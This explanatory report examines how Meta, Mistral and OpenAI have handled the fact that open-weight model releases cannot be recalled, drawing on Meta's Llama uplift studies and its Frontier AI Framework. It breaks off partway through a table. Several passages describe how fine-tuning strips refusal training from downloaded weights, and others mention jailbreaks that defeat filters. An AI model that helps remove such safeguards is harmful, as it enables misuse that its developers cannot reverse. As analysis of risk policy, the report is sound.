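# How AI developers have addressed the permanence of open-weight releases, 2023–2025

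## What a developer gives up by publishing model weights

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, the French company Mistral AI and OpenAI each released such models between 2023 and 2025. After release, the developer cannot recall, repair or switch off the downloaded copies. It keeps that control over a closed model, which people can use only through the developer's own product or programming interface (API). The three companies have described this loss of control differently, and critics dispute how much it affected what the companies tested and released.

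### Weights, fine-tuning and refusals

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model predicts text well. The US government defines weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output in response to inputs. This definition appears in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a 2024 request for public comment from NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing hardware has a working model.

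People who download a model's weights may not have the data or code that produced it, so "open-weight" is a more accurate name than "open source" for most public models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review with contributors from some thirty countries. Meta's Llama models, for instance, have restrictive licences and come with code for running them but not for training them. The same review describes a range of access, from models kept entirely within a company, through chat applications and APIs, to weights that anyone can download. Downloading matters for permanence because a downloaded model runs on machines unknown to the developer, while every request to a closed model passes through computers controlled by the developer or a cloud company under contract to it.

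Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller body of data or tasks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's own procedure. Staff take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it on examples of ideal answers. Then they have it write answers, score them, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Refusal training works the same way, with declining as the right answer to a harmful request.

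Safety training teaches a model to refuse, but it usually leaves the knowledge behind the refusal in the weights. Anyone who has the weights can train the model to comply instead by fine-tuning it on examples of compliance. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. It concludes that tamper resistance can at best make this onerous. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something else.

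### What a developer can do after launch

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) draws on cybersecurity practice to list what a developer can do when something goes wrong with a model already in use. The developer can block particular users, limit how often anyone queries the model, filter outputs or remove features, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. The paper excludes open models such as Llama 2 because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable" for them.

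A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to patch the model for all its users. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, in a way that made it flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and required nothing from users. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's 2025 open-weight models, which had more than 3 million monthly downloads from the hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI had no way to roll that model back. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model, but it cannot make anyone install it, and the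 old version keeps working.

Filters are separate programs that inspect requests and answers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company launched its closed model Fable 5 in 2026 with a deliberately broad biology filter, then spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules and retraining it while customers kept using the model. An open-weight developer can publish a filter too, and a business that builds on the model may well run it, but someone who wants harmful answers will leave it out.

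A developer can monitor use and ban accounts only if it sees the traffic. OpenAI (2024), in its response to the NTIA's request for comment, described working with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI wrote that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with OpenAI. A developer that also offers its open model as an online service can monitor that service, but a user it bans can move to another host.

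The bluntest control a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights is the ability to withdraw the model. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, though it argued that a flaw this narrow did not justify a recall. It was also able to reverse the shutdown, and restored access on 1 July (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The fix was a single filter tuned to the technique in question, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls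 Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, contrasts this shutdown with published weights, over which the developer has no such control.

Microsoft tried to withdraw an open model, but a copy remained available. The company published VibeVoice, which turns text into speech, on 25 August 2025. Eleven days later, it announced on the project page, *VibeVoice* (2025), that it had removed the speech-generating code after discovering uses "inconsistent with the stated intent". A user had uploaded a copy of the largest version the day before. *vibevoice-models*, a community collection on Hugging Face, uses that copy and a community version of the removed code. Microsoft has since released newer VibeVoice models, but they do not replace the old one.

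The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates removal from a hosting site as still a significant barrier to casual misuse, but notes that motivated people can find a copy elsewhere. The safeguard that best survives release is keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights. The same report cites evidence that removing harmful material from the training data prevents adversarial fine-tuning (fine-tuning a model as an attacker would) ten times more effectively than defences added after training. However, a developer has to do this before launch, so it doesn't help with a flaw found later.

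A developer keeps its legal rights after release. A licence can forbid certain uses and withdraw permission from users who break its terms. A company with lawyers and a reputation to protect will probably comply. But a copy still exists after its user loses the legal right to use it, and the developer must first find out who has it, without any logs. Some permissive licences, such as the MIT licence used for VibeVoice, have no clause for withdrawing permission. The community collection distributes the VibeVoice weights under the same terms.

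### The same flaw in a closed and an open model

Suppose two developers release equally capable models on the same day, one closed and one with open weights. A month later, a university group finds that either model, when connected to common software tools, can guide an untrained person through a difficult step in making a dangerous pathogen. Neither developer's tests had caught this. Such late discoveries are quite likely. O'Brien and colleagues point out that risk assessment methods are young, that some misuse appears only once real users have the model, and that outsiders keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model, such as giving it tools or automating the prompts.

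The closed developer can act within hours. It tightens the filter on the relevant biology, or turns off the tool connections for everyone except customers it has vetted. Next it searches its logs for accounts that asked about the dangerous step, and bans the ones that look malicious. How far back it can search depends on what it kept. Anthropic required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks on the safeguards. In this example, 30 days would roughly cover the period since launch. Over the following weeks the developer retrains the model and replaces the old version. If nothing else works, it withdraws the model, which causes some disruption for customers who rely on it. It can keep the details private until the repair is in place. However, it cannot take back answers the model has already given, and a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the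 safeguards) may defeat the filter.

The open developer might well have heard about the problem sooner, since far more people can examine its model closely, but it has fewer ways to respond. It can switch off its own hosted version, if it has one, and ask Hugging Face and the cloud companies to remove the weights. It has no record of who has used the capability, so it cannot tell a near miss from an emergency. It can train and publish a corrected version, which responsible businesses will eventually adopt, but the people it is worried about have no reason to switch. If the developer explains the problem fully enough to persuade users to upgrade, it also tells everyone holding the old weights what those weights can do.

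The developer's only remaining option is to help others prepare, for example by warning public health agencies and the companies that synthesise DNA to order. In 2024 OpenAI recommended measures like these for any model that tests had shown to pose severe risks, but it recommended giving the warning before a wide release, so that defenders would have time to act. In this example the attackers have already had the weights for a month. The amount of harm also depends on other factors, including whether existing models already offered the same help (the question of marginal risk).

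### The releases and documents compared

The record of what Meta, Mistral and OpenAI said and did runs through these dates:

- **July 2023:** Meta releases Llama 2, a family of open-weight language models.
- **September 2023:** Mistral AI releases Mistral 7B, its first model.
- **July 2024:** Meta releases Llama 3.1, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publishes an essay defending open release.
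- **February 2025:** Meta publishes its Frontier AI Framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities would lead it to withhold a model or stop developing it.
- **August 2025:** OpenAI releases gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, with a model card acknowledging that it could not revoke access.

These are documents of different sorts, written for different readers, and a developer can sound more or less careful depending on which one a critic picks up. Four questions make the comparison fairer:

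1. Did the developer name permanence in its public statement?
2. Did permanence change what the developer tested?
3. Did the developer set a stricter bar than a closed release would have faced?
4. Has permanence delayed or stopped a release?

An open model needs different safety tests from a closed one because it faces different attackers. Testing a model with its refusals in place gives a fair idea of what most users of a closed product will encounter, but it misses the version of an open model that an attacker would build by removing them. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that a rigorous assessment of an open release should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) described such testing as "currently uncommon in practice".

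Standards for open and closed releases are hard to compare because the same written rule can affect the two differently. Under the policy OpenAI described in 2024, it would not deploy a model with a "High" risk rating unless safeguards brought the risk down to "Medium". Filters and monitoring might do that for a closed model, but a developer cannot rely on them for an open one, so the same rule should permit fewer open releases. A developer could therefore hold open releases to a stricter standard without writing a separate rule for them. It could also apply the rule carelessly and count safeguards that downloaders will remove.

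Delays are the most visible evidence of caution, but perhaps the easiest to misread. Companies also postpone releases for commercial and technical reasons, and a developer that never delayed a release may simply have had no model that came near its threshold for withholding one.

A developer can acknowledge permanence and still fall short on the other three counts, because acknowledging it takes one sentence, while the rest require money, time or giving up a product. Such a developer may still be sincere. In the same 2024 comment, OpenAI wrote that losing system-level safeguards, meaning protections outside the weights, had "limited consequences" for the time being, since even its most capable models did not rate as especially risky. On that view, permanence is real and will matter once models are dangerous enough. The view is weakest in its judgement that models are not dangerous yet, which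 rests on the developer's own tests. If those tests left the model's refusals in place, or used only the attack methods known at launch, the developer may find out that it was wrong only after the weights are public.

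## Meta's case for releasing Llama 2 and Llama 3.1

Meta argued that its models were too limited to do much damage, and that openness makes AI safer. When it released Llama 2 in July 2023, its executives relied mostly on the first argument. A year later it released Llama 3.1, a far stronger model. It tested whether this model helped attackers, and Zuckerberg wrote a long essay arguing that open models are safer than closed ones. Meta calls its models "open source", but its arguments are about publishing weights.

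### Llama 2: limited models and many testers

Meta released Llama 2 in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each came as a pretrained model, which continues the text it receives, and as a chat model, which Meta had trained further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. The accompanying paper, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), states that open release, "when done safely, will be a net benefit to society".

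Touvron and colleagues' reasons for releasing Llama 2 were partly economic. Training the Llama 2 family took 3.3 million hours of computation on specialised chips, and publishing the weights spares everyone else that expense. Small businesses can build on the models, and academics, civil society groups and policymakers can look for flaws in them. Touvron and colleagues acknowledged that some users would have bad intentions and that problems such as toxic output remained unsolved, but wrote that this only deepened their commitment to working in the open.

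In its launch announcement, *Meta and Microsoft Introduce the Next Generation of Llama*, Meta (2023) said of open release, "we believe it's safer." It argued that developers and researchers could stress-test the models and solve problems quickly as a community, while its own teams could learn from how people used the models and fix vulnerabilities.

The updated versions that Touvron and colleagues promised do fix many flaws, since businesses have good reason to install them. But a fraudster who finds that the old model writes good scam letters will keep using it.

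Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that the models could not do much. He told the BBC that they were "great gigantic auto-fill tools", far short of the superintelligent machines people feared (Taylor, 2023, *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually ‘quite stupid’*). Wendy Hall, who co-chaired a British government review of AI, had likened the release to handing out a template for a nuclear bomb. Clegg called this "complete hyperbole", according to The Independent's *Talk of AI dangers has ‘run ahead of the technology’*. He added that companies were already open-sourcing models all the time, so such models would exist whatever Meta did.

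If Clegg was right, permanence mattered little, because the weights contained nothing worth recalling. But he was describing the models as they stood that week, and people can go on improving published weights for years. In April 2024, Dwarkesh Patel asked Zuckerberg on the Dwarkesh Podcast whether a country with enough computing power could keep making Meta's published models smarter. Zuckerberg agreed that companies around the world had built new models from Llama 2 70B, but he thought the architecture set a ceiling and that such improvements "can't go infinitely from there". He seems to have been right about Llama 2. Hardly anyone planning an attack in 2026 would choose it, but only because far stronger models are now free to download.

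Meta red-teamed Llama 2 before release. More than 350 people, including employees, contractors and specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and election fraud, tried to provoke harmful answers from the models. Touvron and colleagues report that, for the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of successful attack prompts per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of attack and retraining. Testers also checked whether the models could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The paper describes those results in half a sentence, as "marginal" and "mitigated".

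These results describe the chat models. Meta specified in its announcement that it had red-teamed its fine-tuned models, but it also published the pretrained models, which had no refusal training. An attacker who wanted a model without refusals could simply use one of those. Touvron and colleagues advised users of the pretrained models to be "particularly cautious", which is good advice for careful developers but doesn't prevent deliberate misuse.

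The Llama 2 paper also states that Meta's testing "has not — and could not — cover all scenarios", and concludes that anyone deploying Llama 2 should test their own application. The limits of testing could equally have been a reason for caution about publishing a model that Meta could not take back. Meta did delay a 34-billion-parameter version because it lacked the time to red-team the model sufficiently.

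### The licences

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* comes with an acceptable-use policy that forbids uses including terrorism, weapons development, malware and disinformation. Developers who build on Llama 2 must tell their users about any known dangers. If a user breaks the terms, Meta may end the agreement, and the user must then "delete and cease use" of the model.

That clause is the closest thing to a recall in the Llama 2 release, and it applies only if the user has done something wrong. If researchers discovered that Llama 2 could help make a weapon, a company that had kept to every term could lawfully go on running it. Meta might try to change the acceptable-use policy, which is on its website and forms part of the licence, but the licence does not expressly allow it to withdraw a model for safety reasons.

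Meta's strictest control over who could have the weights was commercial. Only companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out needed Meta's permission in advance. Fortune (2023) noted that this requirement was oddly at odds with the altruistic tone of the launch. Zuckerberg later explained on the podcast that he wanted a share of the revenue if a large cloud company resold the model.

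A year later, Meta kept the termination clause and the 700-million threshold in the Llama 3.1 licence but relaxed another restriction. The Llama 2 licence had barred people from using the model's answers to improve other language models. The Llama 3.1 licence allowed this, but if developers distribute the resulting model, its name has to begin with "Llama". Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, welcomed the change. Training on a stronger model's answers is a standard way of passing on its abilities, so the change also increased what Meta could not take back. Models trained on Llama 3.1's answers would remain even if every copy of Llama 3.1 disappeared.

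### What Meta tested before releasing Llama 3.1

Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024 and called its largest version, with 405 billion parameters, the first open source model at the frontier. Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), published the same day, reported that the company had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in what malicious actors could do with the model. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do harm, which Meta judged against what someone could do with the internet but without the model.

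*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) described the cyberattack study, which recruited 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half with technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each volunteer spent an hour on a simulated attack with internet access but no language model, then an hour on a different attack of similar difficulty with both internet access and the 405-billion-parameter model. The researchers recorded how many phases of the attack each person completed, from scouting the network to gaining higher privileges on it, and how long each phase took.

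With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and spent about nine minutes less on each, while experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes on each. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice completed a whole attack, with or without the model.

Wan and colleagues pointed out that results varied so much from person to person that the study could have detected only a large effect. Everyone worked without the model first, so practice may have improved their scores in the second hour. Other factors may have lowered those scores. Some volunteers had meetings to get to, and some let the model finish long answers because they thought the observers wanted complete output. The 22% gain among novices is compatible with either no effect or a useful one. Meta could have launched a closed model, run a larger study and then reversed its decision, but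 it could not recall Llama 3.1's weights, so any larger study had to come before release.

Meta gave teams of two six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the main technical paper, some teams had no formal scientific training and others had moderate training and practical experience. The plans had to cover obtaining an agent, producing it, turning it into a weapon and delivering it. Control teams used the internet, while the others also had Llama 3 models that could search the web, run code and draw on a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Specialists then scored the plans for accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and likelihood of success, in several rounds designed to reduce individual bias.

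Teams with Llama did not score significantly higher overall, with either model, or on either chemical or biological plans. Meta concluded that releasing the models had a low risk of increasing the danger from chemical or biological weapons. The study is better evidence than red teaming could supply, because it measured what people achieve with the model and because Meta gave the model tools that a serious attacker would want. A preliminary study had checked that the sample would be large enough, but the paper gives neither the number of teams nor their scores, so a reader can't tell how small an effect the study would have detected. The study also scored only written plans, which leave out the work of finding out why an experiment failed.

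A week after Meta released Llama 3.1, the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, objected that the company had run "a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system". As far as the group could tell, Meta had tested only the version trained to refuse harmful requests. Others had removed the safety training from Llama 2 for about $200, and the group saw no evidence that Meta had checked whether Llama 3.1 could help with biological weapons once its safety training was removed.

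The objection is right about fine-tuning but does not apply to all of the tests. Wan and colleagues also had Llama try to persuade simulated victims to open malicious attachments, using a "helpful-only" model without safety training so that refusals would not hide what it could do. Human graders gave it 2.62 out of 5 for persuasiveness, against 2.90 for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. A helpful-only model is close to what an attacker gets by removing refusals. Neither paper makes clear whether the volunteers in the two uplift studies had such a model. If their version could refuse, the results partly reflect refusals that an attacker could remove.

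Open weights also let attackers fine-tune a model to give it new skills, for instance by training it on records of successful break-ins. Testing a helpful-only version doesn't show how well this would work, and Meta's papers report no test that does. The closest was an experiment by Wan and colleagues in which Llama models tried to attack a Windows server without human help. In 85 runs, the models found open ports and sometimes identified weaknesses, but every attempt to exploit one failed. Wan and colleagues warn that malicious users might do better by fine-tuning the model, improving the prompts or building it into a more elaborate agent, but Meta published the weights without measuring how much fine-tuning would help.

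*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains that Meta's red team concentrated on prompts to imitate the more likely real-world attacks. Zuckerberg similarly said on the podcast that most people would use the model without modifying it. This reasoning is sensible for everyday harms but less convincing for weapons, where the danger comes from a handful of determined people who would modify the model.

Several of the safeguards Meta recommended for Llama 3.1 also depend on the host's cooperation. Meta released Llama Guard 3, which filters requests and answers, and Wan and colleagues wrote that monitoring could reduce phishing from "benevolently hosted" models. They expected developers to install the filters, and assumed they had when judging risks to a developer's own application. That seems fair, since a business has good reason to protect its own product. For risks to outsiders, they also reported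 results without the filters, so on this point Meta accounted for the difference between open and closed release.

### Zuckerberg's argument that open AI is safer

Zuckerberg published his essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, on the day Llama 3.1 came out. He compares open models with Linux, the free operating system that overtook the closed versions of Unix built by large technology companies. Much of the essay is about the benefits to developers and to Meta. On safety, he distinguishes unintentional harm, where an AI system hurts people without anyone running it meaning it to, from intentional harm, where someone uses it against others.

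He classed most of the harms people worry about as unintentional, from bad health advice to an AI system that copies itself or pursues some goal at humanity's expense. He argued that open models should cause less of this harm because anyone can examine them, and he cited the security record of open-source software. That record depends on people installing patches. A company running Linux wants the latest security patch because it is the one at risk, and a clinic whose model gives bad advice is in much the same position. Models are harder to inspect, though, because nobody can find a fault by reading 405 billion parameters the way a programmer reads source code. Outsiders have to learn about a model mostly by experimenting on it.

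Scrutiny also does little to stop a user who wants to exploit a flaw. In the April interview, Zuckerberg had addressed this problem by proposing to strengthen the targets. He said improvements to open-source software reach banks, hospitals and governments, and "The world can get upgraded together pretty quickly." He expected widely available AI to harden these systems in a similar way. If so, it matters less that nobody can patch the attacker's copy of a model. How much less depends on how quickly hospitals and other institutions update their software, and he gave no estimate.

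On intentional harm, the essay takes web search as its baseline. Models learn from material that is already on the internet, so Zuckerberg thought the place to start was whether a model allows more harm than someone could do with what a search engine quickly turns up. The uplift studies put that question to the test. Patel had offered a hard case in the interview: a model that looks at someone's Petri dish and explains why the smallpox sample didn't grow. All the facts might be online, but a search engine won't diagnose the experiment. Patel himself thought the models of 2024 were very far from doing this, and Meta's results were consistent with that. Zuckerberg also accepted in the essay that individuals might one day use AI to create entirely new harms out of public information. The baseline therefore supports the release of a weak model much better than it supports open release in general.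 (Whether to compare a new model with search or with other available models is a separate dispute.)

Zuckerberg argued that once individuals can do that, safety will depend on a balance of power. If everyone has models of roughly the same generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep a lone attacker in check. As evidence, he cited Meta's social networks, where the company's AI systems catch less sophisticated ones run by scammers and propagandists. In the interview, he gave the example of states interfering in elections, and thought Meta was at least winning that arms race for now.

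But Meta controls those networks. It can delete an account or block a message, the sort of power a developer gives up when it publishes weights. Patel pressed Zuckerberg on weapons for which no such control exists: "What if bioweapons aren't like that?" Zuckerberg replied, "I don't know that everything in the world is like that." He agreed that people were right to worry about bioweapons, suggested leaving certain knowledge out of a model's training, and said that a sufficiently bad actor with no opposing AI to balance him "could be a risk". His answer leaves a large exception to the balance-of-power argument, because a defender with a thousand times the attacker's computing power would still have to manufacture and administer a vaccine.

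Zuckerberg also argued that keeping models closed would probably not keep them from China. He wrote that America's adversaries are good at espionage, that most technology companies are poorly protected, and that a model fits on a thumb drive. He concluded that a few large companies and hostile states would probably have the models, while startups and universities went without. His claim about size is roughly right, since at two bytes per parameter the weights of the largest Llama 3.1 model take up about 810 gigabytes, which a portable drive can hold.

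If that is true, a closed developer has less control than it appears to, since it cannot recall a stolen copy either. But a state that steals a model will probably keep it to itself, whereas publication also gives it to extortion gangs and lone extremists who could never have stolen it. Zuckerberg relied on the balance-of-power argument to address those smaller actors, so the espionage argument can be no stronger than that one in their case. Companies can also improve their security, which would further weaken the espionage argument.

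Zuckerberg raised permanence in his case to developers, writing that many organisations do not want to depend on a supplier that can change its model, alter the terms or stop serving them. This is a real advantage of open weights, and Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 under a government order in June 2026 illustrates it better than any example he had at the time. A business running Llama on its own machines would have carried on as usual. A closed developer could partly address this concern by promising to keep old versions available for years, but the order would have overridden that promise.

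Zuckerberg's essay discusses Meta's inability to withdraw Llama only as it affects paying businesses. It does not address the drawback that Meta also cannot withdraw the model from criminals, such as an extortion gang. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta tests its models and tries to reduce risks before release, but he did not discuss what it would do about a danger discovered afterwards.

The omission is defensible if models add little to what search provides, institutions can outmatch attackers later on, and states will steal closed models anyway, because the power to recall a model would then be of little use. But a developer would most want that power if one of those beliefs turned out to be wrong, and Zuckerberg had already acknowledged that one might be when Patel asked him about bioweapons.

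### When Zuckerberg said he would hold a model back

In the April interview, Zuckerberg said that nobody should be dogmatic about open release and that he had not committed to releasing "every single thing that we do". He said Meta would keep a model closed if there were "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and releasing it seemed irresponsible.

Patel asked what such a change might look like, which Zuckerberg found hard to answer in the abstract. He said that any product can behave badly and that Meta's concern was behaviours it would be unable to mitigate. He compared this with social media, where Meta had sorted harmful conduct into 18 or 19 categories and built AI systems to detect each one. Patel pointed out that if the mitigation is fine-tuning, anyone with the weights can undo it. "That's true," Zuckerberg said, and he accepted that some people acting in bad faith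 would "try to strip out all the bad stuff".

These answers imply a stricter standard than Zuckerberg seems to have intended. If Meta should withhold a model whose harms it cannot mitigate, and attackers can remove refusal training, then refusal training should count for little in the decision to release. The decision would depend instead on what knowledge was left out of the weights and on defences elsewhere in society. Zuckerberg mentioned both in the conversation but never applied them to a particular model. Instead he moved on to the danger of concentrated power, saying he worried more about "an untrustworthy actor having the super strong AI".

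He also suggested that open release helps Meta judge its next model, because many outsiders study the current one and report what they find. This may be the best argument for accepting that releases are permanent, provided that each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last. The company can then learn from small, irreversible mistakes before it is able to make a large one. However, Zuckerberg had described the gains from one generation of Llama to the next as "a big step function", which makes the lessons of one release less reliable for judging the next.

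Patel wished Meta would write down in advance which findings would rule out an open release, as other companies had. Zuckerberg called this "a fair point on the existential risk side", but said Meta was focused on present harms such as violence and fraud, and guessed that these would remain the main problem for another generation or two. Meta published thresholds ten months later in its Frontier AI Framework.

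His support for open release also depended on whether it helped Meta. Asked whether he would open-source a model that cost $10 billion and had passed every safety test, he said, "As long as it's helping us then yeah." Open release suited Meta because its main business was not selling access to its models, and it would benefit if others found cheaper ways to run them. If the model became the product, he said, the decision would be "a trickier economic calculation". A later decision to keep a model closed would therefore not by itself show that Meta had found it dangerous.

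Zuckerberg's public position became more guarded the following year. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, reported that his July 2025 post on "personal superintelligence" cited the risks of advanced AI as a reason for this caution. By August 2026 he was again arguing for open source, in an essay covered by Fortune (2026), but he could no longer rely on Clegg's earlier argument that the models were too stupid to matter. When Meta's researchers tested Llama against a Windows server in 2024, every exploit it tried failed. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, responded to the 2026 essay by pointing to at least three occasions on which AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies.

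## Meta's written thresholds for withholding a model

In April 2024, Patel asked Zuckerberg to write down which findings would rule out an open release. The next month, around the time of a summit in Seoul, Meta promised governments such a document by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. It published the document, its Frontier AI Framework (labelled version 1.1), on 3 February 2025. The framework set levels of danger at which Meta would keep a model from the public or stop developing it (Meta, 2025). A second version followed in April 2026 under a new name.

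In both versions, Meta considers the permanence of a release only in deciding which tests and safeguards a model needs, not as a danger in itself. Meta did not say explicitly until the second version that attackers can keep training weights they have downloaded.

### From imagined disasters to a release decision

Meta based its thresholds on six catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, three in cybersecurity and three involving chemical or biological weapons. One was a fully automated break-in at a large company with a fully patched network protected by multi-factor authentication. Another was the spread of known medium-impact chemical or biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill.

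For each outcome, Meta wrote one or more threat scenarios describing how someone might bring it about. In the weapons example, a small cell gains enough scientific skill from a model to get through complex laboratory work. Meta then listed the abilities a model would need to help, such as graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry, and skill at explaining technical material to non-experts.

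Testing ran in the other direction. Staff first checked whether an early version of the model had the abilities that a scenario required. If it did not, they carried on training and watching. If it did, they ran closer tests, possibly including uplift studies, to see whether the model would let someone carry the scenario out. Meta then assigned one of three levels:

- Moderate: the model gives no significant uplift towards a threat scenario, and Meta may release it.
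- High: the model gives significant uplift but does not enable anyone to carry out a scenario. Meta wrote that in this case "we will not release the frontier AI externally", and it would limit access to a core research team while trying to bring the risk down to moderate.
- Critical: the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the deployment it has planned. Here "we will stop development", and only a small number of experts may have access.

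Meta can reverse a decision to stop development. During the pause, it looks for other obstacles between the attacker and the disaster. If a model enables someone to make a toxin but dispersing it is still too hard, Meta would add dispersal to the framework as a new scenario and test again, and the model's risk rating could drop to high. The reasoning is sound, since completing one step of an attack is not enough to cause a catastrophe. But it allows Meta to change the threshold after a model has crossed it, when the company has already paid for the training and has a strong incentive to find another obstacle.

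Meta set no numerical thresholds. It wrote that the science of evaluation could not yet provide definitive measures of uplift, so experts would deliberate and senior managers would approve the result. For any model below the critical risk level, they would weigh the technology's benefits as well as its risks.

### What "uniquely" lets through

Three days after the framework's publication, the Center for AI Policy, in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), asked what "uniquely" meant, and whether a model would still count if another model or a small group of human experts could enable the same attack. Meta's glossary suggests an answer by defining a model as critical if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". On that reading, a second model with the same dangerous ability is not critical, because attackers already have the first.

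One argument for such a test is that holding back a model protects nobody if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, and it deprives honest users of something useful. But the test leaves a gap between the high and critical levels, because a model that fully enables an attack without being the only one to do so fits neither description. Meta might still rate such a model high for its uplift, but the glossary defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have existing AI models as well as the internet. If another developer's model already enabled the attack, Meta's might show little uplift against that control group and come out as moderate. If the earlier model were closed, its developer could later repair or withdraw it, while Meta's open model would go on working.

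The Center for AI Policy also objected that a model had to show all the enabling abilities before it counted, so one that helped with a single important step would not count. This is a fair reading of the first round of tests, and it matters because attackers have skills of their own, and a cell that includes a trained chemist doesn't need a model to supply the chemistry.

### Open release as a safety measure

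Meta presented openness as part of its safety work. It wrote in the framework that publishing weights lets the wider community independently assess a model's abilities, which would make models safer and improve the science of risk evaluation. Meta added in the accompanying announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), that these assessments help it anticipate and mitigate risk. It also called open sourcing "not optional" and essential to American leadership in technology and national security, even though the framework sets out when Meta would withhold a model.

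As Zuckerberg had suggested to Patel, outsiders' findings can help Meta judge its next model, but they come too late to affect the decision to release the current one. If outsiders showed that a released model deserved a high-risk rating, Meta's rule for that level would restrict the model to a core research team. Meta could do that with a closed model, but not with one that thousands of people had copied. Meta wrote that it might re-evaluate models after revising the framework, but it set out no procedure for an open model that then failed. The closest it came was a plan to research better ways of monitoring open source models after release.

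### Where irreversibility enters

Meta's framework uses "irremediable" to describe harm that can't be remedied once it has happened, not whether Meta can take back a released model. To get onto Meta's list, an outcome had to be plausible, catastrophic, "net new" (impossible at that scale, by that attacker or at that cost with existing tools), and "instantaneous or irremediable". Meta explained the last criterion as meaning that people feel the impact immediately, or that it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. The wording is identical in both versions of the framework.

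This focus is defensible. If a pathogen is already spreading, withdrawing the model that helped to make it will not stop it, so a closed developer must rely on prevention too. But withdrawal might still stop the next attacker. It would be especially useful against harms that build up slowly, which the criterion tends to exclude. A slow harm from a closed model may have a remedy precisely because the developer can withdraw the model, whereas the same harm from an open model may have none. Meta chose its outcomes before anyone proposed releasing a particular model in a particular way, so it had no occasion to notice the difference. (It may not have applied the criterion very strictly. Large-scale scams are on the list, though they accumulate victim by victim.)

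The definition of critical risk leaves more room to consider irreversibility, because it depends on whether Meta can mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context". The same risk scale applies to open and closed releases, but a model's rating can change with the release plan, much as it could under OpenAI's 2024 policy. A model that would uniquely enable a weapons scenario might be acceptable in Meta's own apps, where Meta can filter content and ban accounts, but critical if Meta planned to publish the weights.

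How much stricter this makes the rule depends on which safeguards Meta counts. In version 1.1, Meta gave four examples: fine-tuning, misuse filtering, screening by country and sanctions list, and staged release. An attacker with the weights can undo the fine-tuning and leave out the filtering. Screening controls who gets the weights from Meta but not who gets them from the first downloader. Staged release retains some value because it happens before the weights are public and gives outsiders time to prepare. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the mitigations, as far as Meta had detailed them, as "not promising", which seems right for open weights.

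Version 1.1 also left a gap in testing. Meta promised to account for the tools and software that attackers might combine with a model, and to assess how the model's capabilities could grow, but it did not commit to training a model as an attacker would. The passage on testing safeguards with jailbreaks covers only models Meta was not considering for external release. This may have been a drafting error, since version 2 extends such tests to models in general.

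### Version 2: the same scale, with a harder test for open weights

In the second version of its framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of 7 April 2026, Meta kept the three levels but changed the criteria for placing a model in each level and the consequences of that placement.

| Level | Version 1.1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
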